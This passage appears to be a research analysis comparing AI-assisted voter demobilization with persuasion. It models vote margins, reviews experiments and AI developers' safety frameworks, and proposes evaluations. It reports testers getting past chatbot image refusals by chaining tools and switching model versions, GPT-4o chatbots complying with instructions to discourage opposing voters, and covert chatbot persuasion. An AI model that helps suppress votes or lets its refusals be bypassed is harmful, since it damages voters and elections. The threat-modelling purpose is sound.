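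An attacker could concentrate on a group without being hostile to it. Where race or neighborhood predicts party better than anything else in the available data, targeting by race or neighborhood is the easiest way to avoid discouraging the attacker's own side. The suppression advertisements of 2016 went disproportionately to non-White voters in battleground states. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues found that mobilization was about equally effective for White and non-White citizens. If the same is true of demobilization, unequal harm would come mainly from the attacker's choice of targets and from differences in how many people are wavering, rather than from differences in susceptibility.

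Even a campaign that treated everyone alike would not affect all groups equally. Tomas-Valiente and colleagues argue that mobilization usually makes the electorate more representative, because adding a few points to the turnout of people who rarely vote is a large proportional increase. Demobilization would make it less representative. The discouraging push in the first table removes about a sixth of the votes of people with a 10% chance of voting, but only about a hundredth of the votes of people with a 95% chance. People who rarely vote lose few votes per hundred people, but as a group they lose a much larger share of their influence than regular voters do.

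Poorer communities may be especially vulnerable to demobilization. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, campaigns reach poor Americans much less than rich ones, and the gap is growing. Campaigns tell people about elections and give them reasons to take part, so people who hear less from them have fewer chances to hear a false claim corrected or a discouraging one answered.

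## How many votes could each kind of attack move?

For a race between two parties, a short calculation compares the attacks. Let N be the number of people an attacker targets and r the reach, meaning the share of them who receive the message and attend to it. If d is the drop in turnout among the people reached, and q is the share of the lost votes that would have gone to the opponent, then

change in margin from demobilization = N × r × d × (2q − 1)

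The last term subtracts the votes of the attacker's own supporters who stay home.

For persuasion, let p be the share of people reached who switch sides. A switched vote counts twice, so

change in margin from persuasion = 2 × N × r × p

If both attacks target the same number of people and have the same reach, they break even when

d = 2p / (2q − 1)

Suppose a persuasive message converts 0.3% of the people it reaches. To move the margin as much, a demobilizing message has to lower turnout by 1.0 percentage point if q = 0.8, or by 2.0 points if q = 0.65. If each message has an effect of 0.3 points and reaches a million people, persuasion moves the margin by 6,000 votes, and demobilization with q = 0.8 moves it by 1,800.

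The table gives the drop in turnout, in percentage points, that demobilization needs to break even.

| Share of people reached who switch sides (p) | q = 0.65 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.3% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.7% | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1.75% | 11.7 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 3.5 |

Intent-to-treat effects already allow for people who never saw the message, so r should be 1 when d or p is an effect of that kind. The value of p must also be a share of votes. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That figure, from the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, can't be used for p because it measures movement on a 100-point preference scale, and a voter can move from 90 to 86 in favour of Trump and still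 vote for him.

The two attacks also often differ in reach. The break-even drop is then multiplied by the persuader's reach and divided by the demobilizer's. For a chatbot that converts 1.75% of the people it talks to, the break-even drop at q = 0.8 is 5.8 points with equal reach. If only one person in 100 talks to the chatbot, while a discouraging text reaches everyone, it falls to 0.06 points.

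### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies the formulas to a million targeted voters, using effects from the experiments in earlier sections.

| Attack on a million voters | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demobilization by mass message | 300 | 1,320 | 10,400 |
| Persuasion by mass message | 0 | 1,000 | 14,000 |
| Persuasion by chatbot, with likely reach | 60 | 350 | 1,680 |
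| Persuasion by chatbot, if all million talked to it | 12,000 | 35,000 | 84,000 |

For demobilization, the low case is a 0.1-point drop in turnout with q = 0.65. It reverses the effect of robocalls before a national election, which raise turnout by about that much. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* gives the same figure for letters about politics, although the group, which organises volunteers to write to voters, calls the effect too small to interpret. Turnout among those voters was already 69%. Vote Forward's other letters raised turnout by 0.6 points among people whose turnout was only 33%. The middle case reverses the 0.22-point effect of texts from strangers in high-salience elections, with q = 0.8. The high case uses the 1.3-point drop in turnout measured for the Mexican corruption flyer and assumes excellent targeting (q = 0.9).

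The Canadian estimate of a 3-point drop would give 24,000 votes with the same targeting, but the evidence for it is too weak to use here.

The low case for persuasion is zero, the effect Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in general elections. The middle and high cases come from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. In a survey experiment, a video raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 points, measured a month later. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of such an effect would remain if people saw the video outside the survey, as a YouTube advertisement they could not skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The middle case is 1% of 5 points, or 0.05 points, and the high case is 14%, or 0.7 points. The high case is generous for a presidential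 race, because it starts from an opinion about policy rather than a choice of candidate.

For chatbots, the middle case assumes a gain of 1.75 points. That is the average for the two American chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study, which raised their own candidates' shares by 2.1 and 1.4 points. The calculation treats every gain as a vote taken from the opponent, so it gives an upper estimate. The low case assumes a third of that gain, roughly what remained after a month. The high case assumes 4.2 points, half the gap between the two Canadian chatbots. The likely reach is 0.5%, 1% and 2% in the low, middle and high cases, based on campaigns' own reports from 2026.

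Among mass messages, demobilization moves more votes than persuasion in the low and middle cases and fewer in the high case. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse this order. For example, lowering q from 0.8 to 0.65 cuts demobilization's middle estimate from 1,320 votes to 660, below persuasion's 1,000. The choice of persuasion estimate matters far more. Persuasion by chatbot moves about 26 times as many votes as the demobilizing text if everyone has the conversation, but about a quarter as many if 1% do.

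A chatbot that discourages people from voting is also limited by how many people talk to it. Suppose it lowered turnout among those people by 0.74 points, the largest fall in voting likelihood that the American experiment doesn't rule out, and all the lost votes came from the attacker's opponents. If 1% of a million people talked to it, the margin would move by 74 votes.

The table leaves out procedural deception because nobody has measured its effect in a real election. Suppose a false polling date reaches 500,000 people, 2% of them believe it until it is too late to vote, and 70% of those believers would otherwise have voted. That would prevent 7,000 votes and, with q = 0.8, reduce the margin by 4,200. If only 0.2% believe it, the margin falls by 420. Both percentages are guesses, and there is no experimental evidence for choosing between them.

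### Field effects and survey effects

The turnout effect of a text message isn't directly comparable to the opinion change after a chat with an AI, so a larger opinion change doesn't show that persuasion is the far greater danger. The turnout figure covers everyone on the list, including people who deleted the text unread, and it comes from official records days or weeks later. The chatbot figure covers people whom researchers paid to sit through a conversation and then questioned straight afterwards.

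Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured how much this matters in an autumn 2026 experiment, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to spend eight weeks with a version that argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used the normal version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy as part of the final survey.

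The single conversation moved 21% of participants to the chatbot's side on whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved 1%, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. On a broader scale that combined three questions, the covert argument's effect was about a tenth of the single conversation's.

The covert chatbot had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because many users never encountered its argument. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added a news story and suggested topics to bring it up more often. But even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument, and Velez and colleagues found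 that participants who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded.

Survey effects shrink further with time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI changed opinions on British policy issues more than championship debaters and professional canvassers did. When they questioned 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. An attacker who starts talking to voters in the winter before an autumn election could therefore expect to keep about a seventh of the immediate effect.

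Like-with-like comparisons give conflicting results. In field experiments, turnout effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points, if reversed, would be larger than the persuasion effect, which is about zero. That favours demobilization, though almost all the turnout figures come from attempts to raise turnout. At q = 0.8, a persuasion effect of 0.07 points, too small for most surveys to detect, would move as many votes as a 0.22-point drop in turnout. In the survey by Lin and colleagues, persuasion worked and discouragement had no visible effect. That favours persuasion, though the chatbot was trying to do both at once.

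The disagreement may have a real cause. Changing someone's mind takes argument, and a paid participant has time for it. A text message is too short for much argument, but it can remind people of something they were already half inclined to do or skip.

### How close does a race have to be?

A few hundred or a few thousand votes could decide a close election. George W. Bush's official lead in Florida in 2000 was 537 votes. Fortune (2025) reports that Joe Biden won Sauk County, Wisconsin, by 615 votes in 2020 and Donald Trump won it by 626 in 2024. But Biden's lead in the whole state in 2020 was more than 20,000, according to a press release on WisPolitics.

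But an attacker cannot target a million opponents in a county where about 36,000 people vote. In an evenly divided place, half the voters support the attacker's side, so a list with q = 0.8 can include at most about five-eighths of the electorate. As the list grows beyond that, q falls. If the list includes everyone, q is 0.5 and the attack gains nothing, a limit that does not apply to persuasion.

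The table gives the most votes that each mass-message attack could move if the attacker targeted as many people as these limits allow. It uses approximate vote totals of 36,000 for the county, 3.3 million for Wisconsin and 6 million for Florida.

| Race | Actual margin | Demobilization, middle case | Demobilization, high case | Persuasion, middle case | Persuasion, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
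| Sauk County, 2020 | 615 | 30 | 210 | 36 | 500 |
| Wisconsin, 2020 | Just over 20,000 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 3,300 | 46,000 |
| Florida, 2000 | 537 | 5,000 | 35,000 | 6,000 | 84,000 |

Sauk County's result is the hardest of the three to overturn even though its margin is nearly the smallest in votes, because those 615 votes were almost 2% of the total. Florida's 537-vote margin was about 0.01%. In the middle cases, either attack could overturn only a result with a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point or less. Statewide margins that small are rare, and an attacker would have to guess in advance where one would occur.

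In the high cases, an attack could move enough votes, or nearly enough, to change the result of a race like Wisconsin's. To do that, the attacker would have to contact well over a million people with a message as effective as the best ones in the literature, while both parties are contacting the same people.

### How many people talk to campaign chatbots?

The estimate of 1% for a chatbot's reach is based on several independent figures. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two.

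Campaigns have since tried the same thing by text message. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts used a virtual assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, again about 0.9%. Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether the conversations changed votes.

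A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, gave similar numbers in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). He said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He also said that 5% to 10% of people reply and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts, or 0.5% to 2% of everyone contacted. The firm has an interest in reporting high figures, and some of the replies may be complaints.

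These services spread quickly during the year. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and, by July 2026, had reached about half of its target of more than 100 for the year. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns were using AI this way by late October, including the campaign of a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who called himself "personally pretty against AI". In nearly all cases, a person writes the first text and the AI takes over only if the recipient replies, so the 99% who don't reply receive only an ordinary text from a stranger.

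Chatbots could reach more people if voters start the conversations themselves. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 58% said they were very unlikely to. Voters undecided between the parties, whom a persuader would most like to talk to, were less interested than committed partisans, and only 9% of them said they were likely to do so.

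People also dislike the idea of campaigns using AI in this way. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of campaign contact. When the description had an AI making the contact instead of a person, people found it less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less, but were not clearly less willing to take part. Because participants judged only a description, the study can't show how people react to receiving a well-written text.

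A company that owns a popular chatbot already has its users' attention and doesn't need to send any texts. If covert persuasion had the same 1-point effect on a million users who all voted, the margin would move by 20,000 votes, more than any mass message in the table of cases. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 32,000 votes in the wrong direction to 74,000 in the right one. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The chatbot would also have fewer natural chances to discuss the election. They cite an analysis by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, which found that elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

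### What does a vote cost?

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. For the chatbot, they divide the cost of a conversation, $2.39 to $3.68 depending on how they recruited people, by a lasting effect of 5 percentage points. For the advertisements, they divide a price of $50 per thousand views by an effect of 0.05 percentage points.

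The two figures rest on very different assumptions. The researchers gave the chatbot its full survey effect but the advertisements only 1% of theirs, the lowest answer from any of their experts. They acknowledge both choices. Using the median answer of 14% for both methods reverses the result, as the table below shows. The table also converts each figure into the cost of moving the margin by one vote. It includes Kling and Stratmann's robocalls, assuming that a discouraging call would work as well as a mobilizing one, with q = 0.8.

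| Method | Cost per voter persuaded or kept home | Cost per vote of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, full survey effect | $48 to $74 | $24 to $37 |
| Chatbot, 14% of survey effect | $341 to $526 | $171 to $263 |
| Video advertisements, 1% of survey effect | $100 | $50 |
| Video advertisements, 14% of survey effect | $7 | $4 |
| Robocalls, sign reversed | $9 | $15 |

Better models would make chatbots cheaper per vote. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that models from 2025 raised support for the immigration policy by 20.3 points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The older models had only matched the video. An effect 50% larger would cut the chatbot's cost per vote by a third, if it lasted as long.

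Chatbots are limited more by how many people they can reach than by money. Prolific, the survey site that supplied the cheapest conversations, has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes nationwide. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would yield 57,000 votes. They think this is probably an upper bound, because people respond better to a university than to other sponsors.

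### Detection, correction and legal risk

All these figures assume that nobody interferes. A simple way to allow for interference is

net change = (1 − c) × gross change − b

where c is the share of the effect that corrections undo before people vote, and b is the number of votes the attacker can expect to lose to a backlash. Take the middle case for demobilization, 1,320 votes, and suppose corrections undo half of it. If exposure would bring out an extra 5,000 opposing voters, a 13% chance of exposure is enough to wipe out the remaining 660. The numbers are invented, but anger over the Wisconsin letters and the high turnout of voters on Florida's list suggest that b can be above zero.

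Persuasion has the same problem to a lesser degree. Users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could detect such a scheme by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers. But a campaign that persuades openly has little to hide. According to NPR, California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a machine, and a campaign can do that and still try to persuade them.

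The law treats deception about voting more harshly than honest discouragement. Kramer's $6 million fine comes to about $626 for each of his 9,581 calls. If the calls had lowered turnout by as much as the Mexican flyer, they would have kept about 125 people at home, and the fine would come to $48,000 for each of them. But he has neither paid nor been convicted, so the fine is a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, and a foreign government can ignore it. Honest discouragement carries little legal risk. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* notes that the 29 state laws on political deepfakes don't govern what a chatbot says about a candidate.

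## What should threat models and AI evaluations measure?

A threat model describes who might attack, by what means, and what the attack needs to succeed. For voter demobilization, the vote calculation already includes most of these elements: how many people a message reaches, how much it lowers their turnout, and how many of them support the other side. AI can change any of these. It can also cut the cost of an attack or make a false message more credible. The table shows the quantity that AI seems to change most for each of three kinds of deliberate attack, and for the mistakes chatbots make when voters ask them for help.

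| Threat | What AI changes most | How well researchers have measured that change | Evidence of an effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural deception | Credibility | Fairly well for cloned voices, hardly at all for forged notices | A small mock election and a weak estimate from Canada |
| Discouragement | Effect per contact | One experiment, which relied on self-reports | No visible effect of AI; drops of just over 1 pp from a few ordinary messages |
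| Intimidation | Credibility | Only tests of whether AI tools will make the images | One non-random comparison, in which turnout rose |
| Accidental misinformation | Reach | Surveys of use that disagree widely | None |

False polling dates took little effort to write even before AI, so a convincing source matters more for procedural deception than easier writing does. But discouraging people from voting takes argument, and a chatbot can answer each person's objections. This only helps with people who talk to the chatbot, about 1% of those a campaign contacts by text.

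Even the direction of intimidation's effect on turnout is uncertain. Ahmed describes how the Brennan Center's testers got AI tools to make a convincing image of a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. Such an image might frighten people away from the polls, or it might anger them into voting, as the threat of removal from the rolls may have done in Florida.

Chatbots can misinform voters by accident, with no attacker involved, and voters seek them out on their own. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was worded. Even 8% is about 20 million people, though many of them will have asked about candidates rather than how to vote.

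A threat model also needs an estimate of how much false information officials can correct before the polls close. That capacity may have fallen in the United States. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center says that the federal cybersecurity agency has stopped much of the training and free help it gave election officials, and that the government has withdrawn from a network for sharing threat information. State administrators had told Hendrix, however, that the states had made up for the loss.

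### What the companies' frameworks cover

The large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for before releasing a model. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three categories and leaves persuasion out. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk. OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, but the reason was that a model had come close to a threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin's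 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It explains how the company meets its legal obligations, including those under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. OpenAI's definition of manipulation covers election interference and "the strategic distortion of human behavior", so a campaign that kept people from voting would count even if it changed nobody's opinions.

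The framework sets three levels of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring models after release suits many of these risks better than testing them beforehand. The argument is sound for procedural deception because any model can write a false polling date, so a capability test would reveal little. The task is to catch the people who ask for one. Monitoring does catch some operations. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated news stories.

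The argument is much weaker for discouragement. Before a model is released, an experiment could measure its ability to talk people out of voting. Monitoring would show what a chatbot wrote, but not who stayed home. It would also miss attackers who run an open model on their own computers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does set a threshold for manipulation, also labelled exploratory. A model crosses it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings through its interactions with people, and so cause severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. Read literally, this requires a change in beliefs as well as behavior, so a chatbot might not qualify if it gave half-committed voters an excuse to skip the election without changing which candidate they preferred. The threshold also leaves out people who never interact with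 the model, such as those who answer a recorded call in a cloned voice.

Google recommends only moderate protection against the theft of such a model, partly because it expects the harm to build slowly and society to be able to defend itself. That expectation is reasonable for persuasion, but voters have almost no time to respond to false information about their polling place on election morning. The April 2026 version added a lower level for weapons that covers "significant but not severe harm". Manipulation has no such level, although an attack that changed the result of one close state race might fit that description well.

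The company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2026), has also published a way of testing for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, an AI without such explicit instructions, or a comparison condition with no AI. They then record attitudes again, give participants a behavioural task and debrief them. The test measures efficacy (how much the AI changes people) and propensity (how readily it uses manipulative methods). A test of demobilization could use the same structure, though a task at the end of a session is very different from voting.

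None of these frameworks describes a test that measures turnout. During the midterms, the companies relied mainly on monitoring and pointing voters to reliable information. OpenAI ran an Election Operations Center to watch for misinformation, and both OpenAI and Anthropic pledged to help guide voters, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, describes the center's purpose as stopping models from going rogue and users from breaking the company's terms. Although a team like this can count the accounts it closes, it has no way to count the people who were kept from voting.

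### How accurate are chatbots' answers about voting?

Outside groups have mostly tested whether chatbots give voters correct information, and their results differ widely. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries common questions about registration, dates, polling places and candidates. In autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In early 2026, the researchers collected another 402 answers in three states and found no errors.

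That result is less impressive than it looks, because Google had begun replacing its written summaries with lists of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers were bare lists, which contain no claims that could be wrong. That leaves at most 323 answers, and a sample of that size could contain no errors even if the true error rate were almost 1%. States United also counted omissions separately from errors, and ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

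A much larger test just before the midterms was less reassuring. An analysis for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covered 151,872 answers from seven AI tools about 63 races (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Some answers about voting and candidates were inaccurate or outdated. Accuracy differed substantially between tools, and there were significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. Another review, of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, found basic facts wrong at rates of up to 48% (Wilkins, 2026, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*).

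The tests used different questions, dates and definitions of an error, so they don't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. They also measure only the chatbots' answers, not whether wrong answers kept people from voting. Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot how to vote, 10% get a wrong answer, and 1% of those miss the election because of it. That would be 10,000 lost votes. But nobody has aimed these errors at one party, and if 52% of the lost votes would have gone to the same side, the margin would change by only 400. The harm would be more lopsided if errors were concentrated in one language or state, so an evaluation should report error rates for each group of voters as well as the average.

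States United's figures on how often AI tools refer voters to official election websites may matter more for deliberate deception. A voter who hears that a polling place has moved can ask a chatbot, and the safest answer is to send the voter to the state's election website. ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers about polling places but in only 33.6% of its other answers. Google's written summaries mentioned it in 55.6% of all answers, and its lists of links, which had no surrounding text, never recommended it.

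Most of these tests use fresh accounts, whereas real users have a history with the chatbot. The Princeton group had 160 ChatGPT users put the same questions from their own accounts, with the chatbot's memory on and off. Memory moved answers slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. Two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant but not for whether they made voting seem worthwhile. With little extra work, researchers could rate the same answers on that point to look for unintended discouragement.

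### Do chatbots refuse to help with suppression?

The Brennan Center tested safeguards as well as accuracy. Six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about elections, even when testers pressed them. But every AI tool in the image part of the study made convincing fakes. In October 2026, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. ChatGPT had become more restrictive by then and answered such requests with cartoons.

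Several of the refusals were easy to get around. Runway, an image and video tool, generated a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but showed ordinary mail instead of ballots. The testers gave the image to Gemini, which put the ballots back. One version of ChatGPT refused to remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake government memo, but the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI has since closed this gap. In the tests, Grok's output stated that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. A chatbot can be wrong about its maker's rules, but a clear ban on voter suppression would at least give testers a rule to check its output against.

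These requests mostly concerned fraud and election security. A test of demobilization would need requests for each kind of attack, across several tools, speeds and steps, and would need repeating because safeguards change within months. It should also include legitimate requests. Unlike a false polling date, an essay in favour of boycotting an election is ordinary political speech, and refusing to write one is a different kind of failure.

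The refusal rate evaluators should require depends on the attack. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for a false polling notice, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one notice, and can send that same notice to a million people. An attack that uses a chatbot to argue with voters needs the model to comply in every conversation, so the same refusal rate would stop most of it. Refusals evidently posed little obstacle in 2024, when the GPT-4o chatbots in the American experiment by Lin and colleagues followed instructions to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

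### What should an experiment record?

If a model will cooperate, evaluators still need to measure how much it can change what people do. In the petition experiments, attitudes were a poor guide to behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the answers correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (r = 0.87) but not with the effect on petition signing (r = −0.15). Ranking models by how informative people find them could therefore easily give the wrong order for their effect on behaviour, though 15 combinations are too few to settle this.

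Averages can also hide the effect an attacker wants. If a chatbot raises turnout by 2 points among 500 supporters of the attacker's candidate and lowers it by 2 points among 500 opponents, average turnout doesn't change, but the margin moves by 20 votes. Evaluators should therefore report results for supporters and opponents separately, and run experiments large enough to estimate both.

Comparing a discouraging chatbot with a neutral one shows whether the conversation has any effect, which the American experiment could not show. Comparing it with a discouraging leaflet written by a person shows what AI adds to an existing threat. Google defines its threshold by the second comparison, so an evaluation needs both comparison groups to help a company decide whether to release a model.

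Evaluations should measure reach separately, because Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck. An evaluation could report the share of people who accept an invitation to talk, the share of those who continue past the first exchange, and the effect on the people who continue. Multiplying the three gives an intent-to-treat effect that can be compared with that of a text message or a robocall.

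### Experiments that cost nobody a vote

Researchers can learn a good deal about demobilization without discouraging any real voters. The most useful next step may be a mobilization trial in which an AI encourages people to vote and researchers check official records afterwards. Such a trial would have to be very large because so few people reply. Suppose turnout is normally about 50%, 1% of those invited talk to the chatbot, and the conversation raises their turnout by 10 percentage points. Turnout across everyone invited would then rise by only 0.1 points, and researchers would need about 3.9 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

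Researchers can avoid this by assigning people only after they reply. A computer would then assign half of them to a conversation about voting and half to one about something unrelated, much as the canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis talked to some people about recycling. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 400 people in each group, or 80,000 texts at a 1% reply rate. Detecting a 2-point effect would take about 9,800 in each group and close to 2 million texts, which is more than the Wisconsin group sent in April 2026 but still feasible. The invitations should be nonpartisan and go to supporters of every party, so that the trial doesn't favour a candidate.

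Such a trial would finally measure how an AI conversation affects validated turnout. Discouragement probably has a weaker effect than encouragement, so the result would also give a rough upper limit on how much a discouraging chatbot could reduce turnout.

Researchers can also safely study warnings and corrections. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,432 registered voters in the last days before the 2024 election. Some read an AI-written article rebutting rumours about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls, and others discussed the same points with a chatbot. A control group got AI-written material on other topics. Everyone then read published articles that made the false claims, but the researchers never told participants that the claims were true. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still present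 when the researchers surveyed 4,385 of the participants again after the election. The article worked about as well as the chatbot.

It would be worth extending the study by looking up whether the participants voted, because the reassuring message that Cao and Athey tested seemed to lower turnout. But the control material would have to change, because it included advice on making a plan to vote, and planning was one of the better techniques for getting people to sign petitions. If that advice raised turnout in the control group, the warnings would wrongly appear to lower it.

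Procedural deception is harder to study safely, since any lie about a real election could keep someone from voting. Researchers could avoid that risk with a mock election, in which participants agree beforehand that some messages might be misleading and then vote on something small but real, such as which charity receives a donation. Barton's experiment recorded only who voted. A larger one could also record who believed a false notice and who checked it, which the threat model is missing. Researchers could give some participants an official-looking postcard in advance, and others a chatbot that knows the correct details, to see which defence works better. People have less reason to turn out for a charity than for a president, so the experiment would measure belief and checking better than the final drop in turnout.

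### Could simulated voters replace real ones?

Simulation seems to avoid the ethical problem because it doesn't risk keeping real people from voting. Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, tried to reproduce Facebook's 2010 experiment with about 20,000 simulated users played by versions of GPT-4.1. The users had demographic profiles from census data and connections from a real Twitter network. Some simulated users saw an appeal to vote, and others saw the same appeal with a list of users they followed who were planning to vote.

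The simulation correctly found that the social message, which named other users, worked better than the plain one. But it put the social message's direct effect at 3.9 points, ten times the 0.39 points in the real experiment. Dividing every result by ten would not fix this, because influence between users was too weak relative to the direct effect. On Facebook, friends of the people who saw the message accounted for 4.7 extra votes for each vote gained directly, compared with 0.4 in the simulation.

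Shirani and Bayati give some reasons for the gap. Their users saw the message for up to 30 days instead of one, had nothing else competing for their attention and never met anyone face to face. They also take the match between the simulated users' stated intentions and final turnout as a sign that intentions reliably predict voting. Much of this match comes from the design, because the election-day instructions included each simulated user's last stated likelihood of voting and a direction to take it into account. Real voters get no such reminder, and the gap between what they intend and what they do is one of the main things an evaluation has to measure.

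The problem is worse for discouragement because no real experiment exists to check a simulation against. Models trained to speak well of voting might resist a discouraging message more than people do, or they might be swayed by it more easily. Simulated voters could still help researchers discard weak wording before a mobilization trial, but they are better suited to testing the chatbot. An evaluator can have a model play thousands of wavering voters, or thousands of campaign workers with a dishonest request, and count how often the chatbot goes along with the voters' doubts or the workers' requests.
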